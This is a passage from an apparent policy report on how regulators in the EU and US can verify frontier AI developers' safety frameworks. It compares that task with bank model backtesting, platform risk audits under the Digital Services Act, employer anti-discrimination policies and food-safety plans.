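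Christoph had suggested in May that the AI Office ask every signatory to show how it was keeping its commitments, so that gaps were found before they became accepted practice. The Commission chose a more selective approach, which saves effort but leaves officials without a common set of formal answers for comparing companies.

#### What has happened since

On 11 September, Regnier said that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly over specific incidents. A month later, officials were still reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which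 adds that the requests alone don't establish a violation.

The AI Office also lets others supply evidence. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. These companies have a legal right to complain about a developer, including about its handling of systemic risk. A bank that found its AI supplier's safeguards didn't work as described could therefore tell the AI Office, and a well-supported complaint might lead to a formal request.

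As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any fine, corrective measure or finding of a breach against a developer under these powers. California also appears to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53, although the Attorney General's office doesn't confirm or deny investigations. The framework duties in New York and Illinois have not yet begun.

Four months without a decision is not surprising. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. No regulator or court has yet publicly decided how much weight a company's framework carries as evidence.

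### Whether regulators can verify what companies claim

California's approach depends on outside checks. A state working group's 2025 report, which first set out the "trust but verify" idea, called outside risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, says that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls on the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. SB 813 and AB 1405 are steps towards a stronger assessment ecosystem. But increasing the number of qualified assessors will achieve little if companies can choose not to use them, so California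 would probably have to require outside assessments at some point, as Illinois has done for audits.

#### Too few people

One objection to relying on regulators is that they have too few staff. In May 2026, Christoph called the AI Office significantly under-resourced and described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small. He cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus also added to the AI Office's work by making it responsible for many AI systems that developers build on their own models.

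Outside experts can fill part of the gap. Arab48 reports that the Commission draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser. But Christoph thinks there are even fewer qualified independent evaluators than officials, and companies, auditors and governments all want to hire them. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and another California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves are not improper, but they show why rules on cooling-off periods could be hard to write, because a strict rule would exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

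#### Too little access

Companies can also be slow to share what they know. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that larger developers had hesitated to give the AI Office information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The Commission could not compel them to share it at the time, but since August it has been able to fine companies that refuse, so this objection is weaker than it was.

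Officials also have to know what to ask for, which is harder. If a company ran an alarming test and left it out of the Model Report, a request for the evaluations listed in the report would not uncover it. A broader request for all cyber evaluations since January might, and the company could be fined for a misleading answer. Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers could help most with this, because they may know about the test.

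#### Trade secrets and security

Developers can reasonably worry that the information they hand over will leak. A full audit report might describe weaknesses in a company's security or a way past its filters, which attackers could use. Competitors might also learn how the company trains its models.

This is a good argument for controlling who sees the details, but a much weaker one against having an audit. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a promised test on 3 May, and that the people who approved the release saw the result on 5 May, without publishing any of the test questions. Existing schemes already limit access to some extent. Illinois publishes only a redacted summary, and evaluators under the Code must protect confidential information. For the most sensitive material, an auditor could read the records on the company's premises and take no copies.

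## How other industries treat a firm's own risk system

Banks, online platforms, employers and food processors run their own systems for preventing harm, and regulators or courts have had to decide how far to trust those systems. Bank supervisors have the most precise method, because they compare a bank's predictions with what happens afterwards.

### Checking bank models against losses

A bank must have capital, mainly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses, and it must have more if it takes more risk. Since the late 1990s, international rules have let banks use their own models to measure the risk of trading losses. A bank has a reason to prefer a model that produces low figures, so the rules require backtesting, which means comparing the model's predictions with the bank's results.

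The Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors agree on common standards, describes how to check a bank's risk model against its actual results in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every day, the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should therefore produce about 2.5 "exceptions" (250 × 0.01), or days when the loss is larger than the estimate. The number of exceptions determines which of three zones the model falls into.

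| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if the model really covers only 97% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The supervisor multiplies the model's risk figure by the number in the third column to set the capital requirement. If the figure is €100 million, the bank needs €300 million of capital in the green zone and €400 million in the red zone. The current version of the rule, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, uses multipliers from 1.5 to 2, so a bank in the red zone must still hold a third more capital than it would in the green zone. The supervisor can also bar the bank from using the model.

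The last column shows that even this test is weak. If results follow a normal distribution, a model that covers 97% of days would need a loss estimate almost 25% higher to cover the required 99%. Yet it would stay out of the red zone in about 78% of years. The Basel Committee acknowledged that no single cut-off could catch most bad models without also rejecting many good ones. It therefore created the yellow zone, where a bank has to hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound.

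Under the current rules, a day also counts as an exception if the bank can't produce its estimate or its result for that day. The bank must document and explain every exception. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level has to stop using its model to set capital and switch to the standardised approach, a calculation that supervisors prescribe. An AI regulator could borrow the rule on missing data by treating a lost test record as a failed test.

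### Why supervisors limited the models

Models of credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay, were harder to trust. The Bank of England's *Implementation of the Basel 3.1 standards* describes studies the Basel Committee did after the global financial crisis. The studies found that banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but assigned materially different levels of risk to the same loans. For instance, two banks might both rank a company among their safest borrowers, while one put its chance of default at 0.1% a year and the other at 0.3%.

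The Basel Committee (2016) proposed to stop banks from using their own models for some loans, such as those to other financial institutions, because the inputs "cannot be estimated with sufficient reliability". Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB* quotes the Committee's explanation that the less likely a default is, the more observations a bank needs to estimate its probability.

Suppose a bank lends to 100 large companies, and each has a 0.1% chance of defaulting in any year. If defaults are independent, the bank has about a 37% chance of no defaults in ten years. If the true risk is twice as high, that chance is still about 14%. Ten years without a default would therefore do little to show whether the true annual risk was 0.1% or 0.2%.

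The banking industry objected through the IIF (2016), an association of financial firms. The IIF agreed that a lack of past losses makes it hard to be precise, but pointed out that it also reflects how safe these loans are. It worried that blunt rules would mostly hurt the better borrowers. This is a fair point about lending, because large companies usually change little from one year to the next. The argument is weaker for an AI developer, because each new model may have capabilities that earlier models lacked, so years without a catastrophe provide limited evidence about the next release.

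The final Basel III reforms kept banks' internal models but restricted them. According to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), supervisors limited the use of the most advanced models for loans that rarely default. They also replaced banks' own models of operational risk, the risk of losses from things like fraud and system failures, with a standardised approach.

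The reforms also stopped a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total that determines how much capital it needs, from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. A bank can still benefit from having a better model than the standard one, but only within that limit. If its models produced €60 billion and the standardised approaches produced €100 billion, it would have to use €72.5 billion.

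The comparison with AI holds for events that happen often. A developer could predict that its filters would miss at most 1% of jailbreak attempts, and outsiders could make 250 new attempts and count the misses. But attackers learn from one another, so a good result might not last. For catastrophes, regulators have no daily results to count and no standardised approach to impose if a company's own analysis fails. A bank can also use its capital to cover a loss that its model failed to predict, but no reserve could make up for a pandemic.

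### Risk assessments by online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is legally much closer to the AI Act. It also requires companies to assess "systemic risks", and the European Commission enforces it against the largest platforms. Article 34 applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health.

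Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that a platform produced its assessment on time and addressed each category of risk in the Act. It is much harder to audit whether the platform's measures are "effective", because the Act doesn't set a figure for, for example, how much harm a recommendation system may do to teenagers. Auditors have to work out much of the standard themselves, so a positive opinion is better evidence that a platform followed the procedure than that it reduced the harm.

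In April 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite in France and Spain without first submitting a risk assessment. The app rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August. The case was relatively simple because officials only had to establish that a required document was missing.

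In preliminary findings in July 2025, the European Commission said that the online marketplace Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. Officials had also run a mystery shopping exercise and found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys. The exercise shows how a regulator can test a company's account of its own risks without relying on the company's records.

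The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers access to public data. None of these breaches depended on the quality of a risk assessment, and outsiders can observe all of them. It is probably easier to prove breaches like these than to prove that a long self-written assessment was not good enough.

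Temu's customers buy products every day, so officials could use mystery shopping to take a sample and see how often something was wrong. An AI regulator can test a model's capabilities, but it can't sample biological attacks that have never happened. It could show that a developer's risk assessment was generic, as the Commission did with Temu's, but it would find it far harder to show that the developer's estimate of the risk was wrong.

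### Anti-discrimination policies in US courts

US employers responded to laws against discrimination by writing anti-harassment policies and setting up grievance procedures. These can help workers, but an employer with an excellent policy can still dismiss someone because of her race, and officials who look only at the policy can miss that.

In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues studied how employers' policies came to influence judges. They call the process "legal endogeneity", in which the organisations a law is supposed to regulate help shape its meaning. Employers adopt similar procedures, people inside them start to see the procedures as a sign of fair management and compliance, and judges then start to share that view. This can happen without dishonesty or corruption, because the procedures look sensible and most large employers have them.

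In a later article from the same data, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman tested whether this reasoning was linked to the outcome of cases. They examined a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, checking whether each judge had used the presence of a policy or procedure to decide if discrimination had occurred, without seriously examining whether it worked. Using logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no result to several factors at once, they found that employers were much more likely to win when judges reasoned this way.

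That doesn't prove that employers won because of their policies. A judge who already thought that the employer should win might have mentioned its policy as one more reason, and a statistical model can't fully rule this out. The sample also leaves out settled disputes, because it consists of written opinions. But even if the policies changed few results, judges were accepting the existence of a procedure as evidence that it worked and that the employer had followed it.

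Edelman developed the argument in her 2016 book *Working Law*. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) summarises her as arguing that organisations create practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it.

Frontier safety frameworks could have a similar effect, especially because legislators drew on them. If every framework has capability thresholds and an advisory committee, a regulator may come to treat these features as evidence of compliance and stop asking whether the thresholds are low enough or whether anyone listens to the committee.

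The AI Office is better placed than a judge to avoid this mistake because it can demand test records and examine a model itself, whereas a judge mostly depends on the evidence that the two sides bring. But it is also more exposed, because before a catastrophe there is no injured person who, like the employee in a discrimination case, knows what happened and has a reason to challenge the company's account. The company may be the only party that knows how its safeguards perform.

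### When companies should plan for themselves

Regulators may still have good reason to require companies to write their own plans. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when such a requirement is the right choice. A regulator can prescribe the technology a company uses, limit the harm it causes, or require it to analyse its risks and plan how to control them. Prescribing technology works best when companies are alike and their methods are stable. Limiting harm works best when officials can measure it cheaply. If neither condition holds, they argue, there is a strong case for the third option, which they call management-based regulation.

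Frontier AI largely fits that description. The few leading developers may be more alike than food-processing companies are, but their technology is far from stable, and officials can't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

#### Why the law has to require both planning and action

A regulator must decide whether to require companies to make plans, to carry them out, or both. Coglianese and Lazer use a calculation to show why enforcing the plans that companies choose to make isn't enough. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that studying its hazards will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will voluntarily do a study that costs less than that.

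Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to spend $2 million on it. The study then has an expected loss of $100,000, so the company is better off not doing it.

Coglianese and Lazer think the law most often has to require firms both to write plans and to carry them out. Massachusetts required only the plans for toxic chemicals, which was enough because companies could often save money by using fewer of them. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. AI developers also have some commercial reasons to avoid disasters, but a safeguard that delays a profitable model for months is unlikely to pay for itself.

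When a law requires a company to write a plan and follow it, officials must be able to judge the plan as well as the company's conduct. Otherwise, companies can write plans that require little of them, like the vague promises that California's law may encourage.

#### What happened in meat plants

In the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to write safety plans. Each plant had to identify the points where contamination could occur, set and monitor a limit for each one, and keep records.

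The plans were often poor. In 2000 and 2001, the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, slightly less than 1% of those it inspected, and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42, the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was well designed. Officials in two of the largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans in their areas could take up to five more years. Evaluators embedded at AI companies would also be on site constantly, but that doesn't help much if they lack the expertise to question the company's plan.

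Food nevertheless became safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and the combined rate of seven bacterial infections fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. The improvement can't all be credited to the new rules, because the department had also set separate limits on Salmonella and *E. coli*, and the figures don't show what would have happened without the plans. But even a badly written plan may make managers pay attention to a danger they had ignored, so the 44 violations don't show that the policy failed.

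The evidence from other industries is less clear. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the federal rule requiring companies to plan against accidents dates from 1992, so some of the improvement may have come earlier. Massachusetts reported that toxic emissions fell 87% between 1990 and 1999, but many other New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such methods can produce good results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be society's main way of protecting the environment.

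### How often the harm happens

Officials could tell that food was getting safer, despite the poor plans, because they could test meat for Salmonella and count illnesses. Banking supervisors can count days with large losses, and the Commission could check toys bought from Temu. In each case, a company's own system was useful as evidence because the outcomes it was meant to control happened often enough for someone to check whether it worked. The example of the American judges shows that someone also has to check those outcomes, since employers often have records of hiring, pay and dismissals whether or not a court examines them.

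When many companies could cause a rare harm, it can still happen often enough for regulators to check how well the companies manage the risk. The federal rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, regulators would expect about 2.5 accidents a year, the same number as the exceptions expected from an accurate bank model. After a few years, they would have a fair idea of whether the companies' plans worked. If ten frontier developers each had the same chance of causing a catastrophe, regulators would expect one about every thousand years. They would have no track record to check the companies' estimates against, and could not responsibly wait for one.
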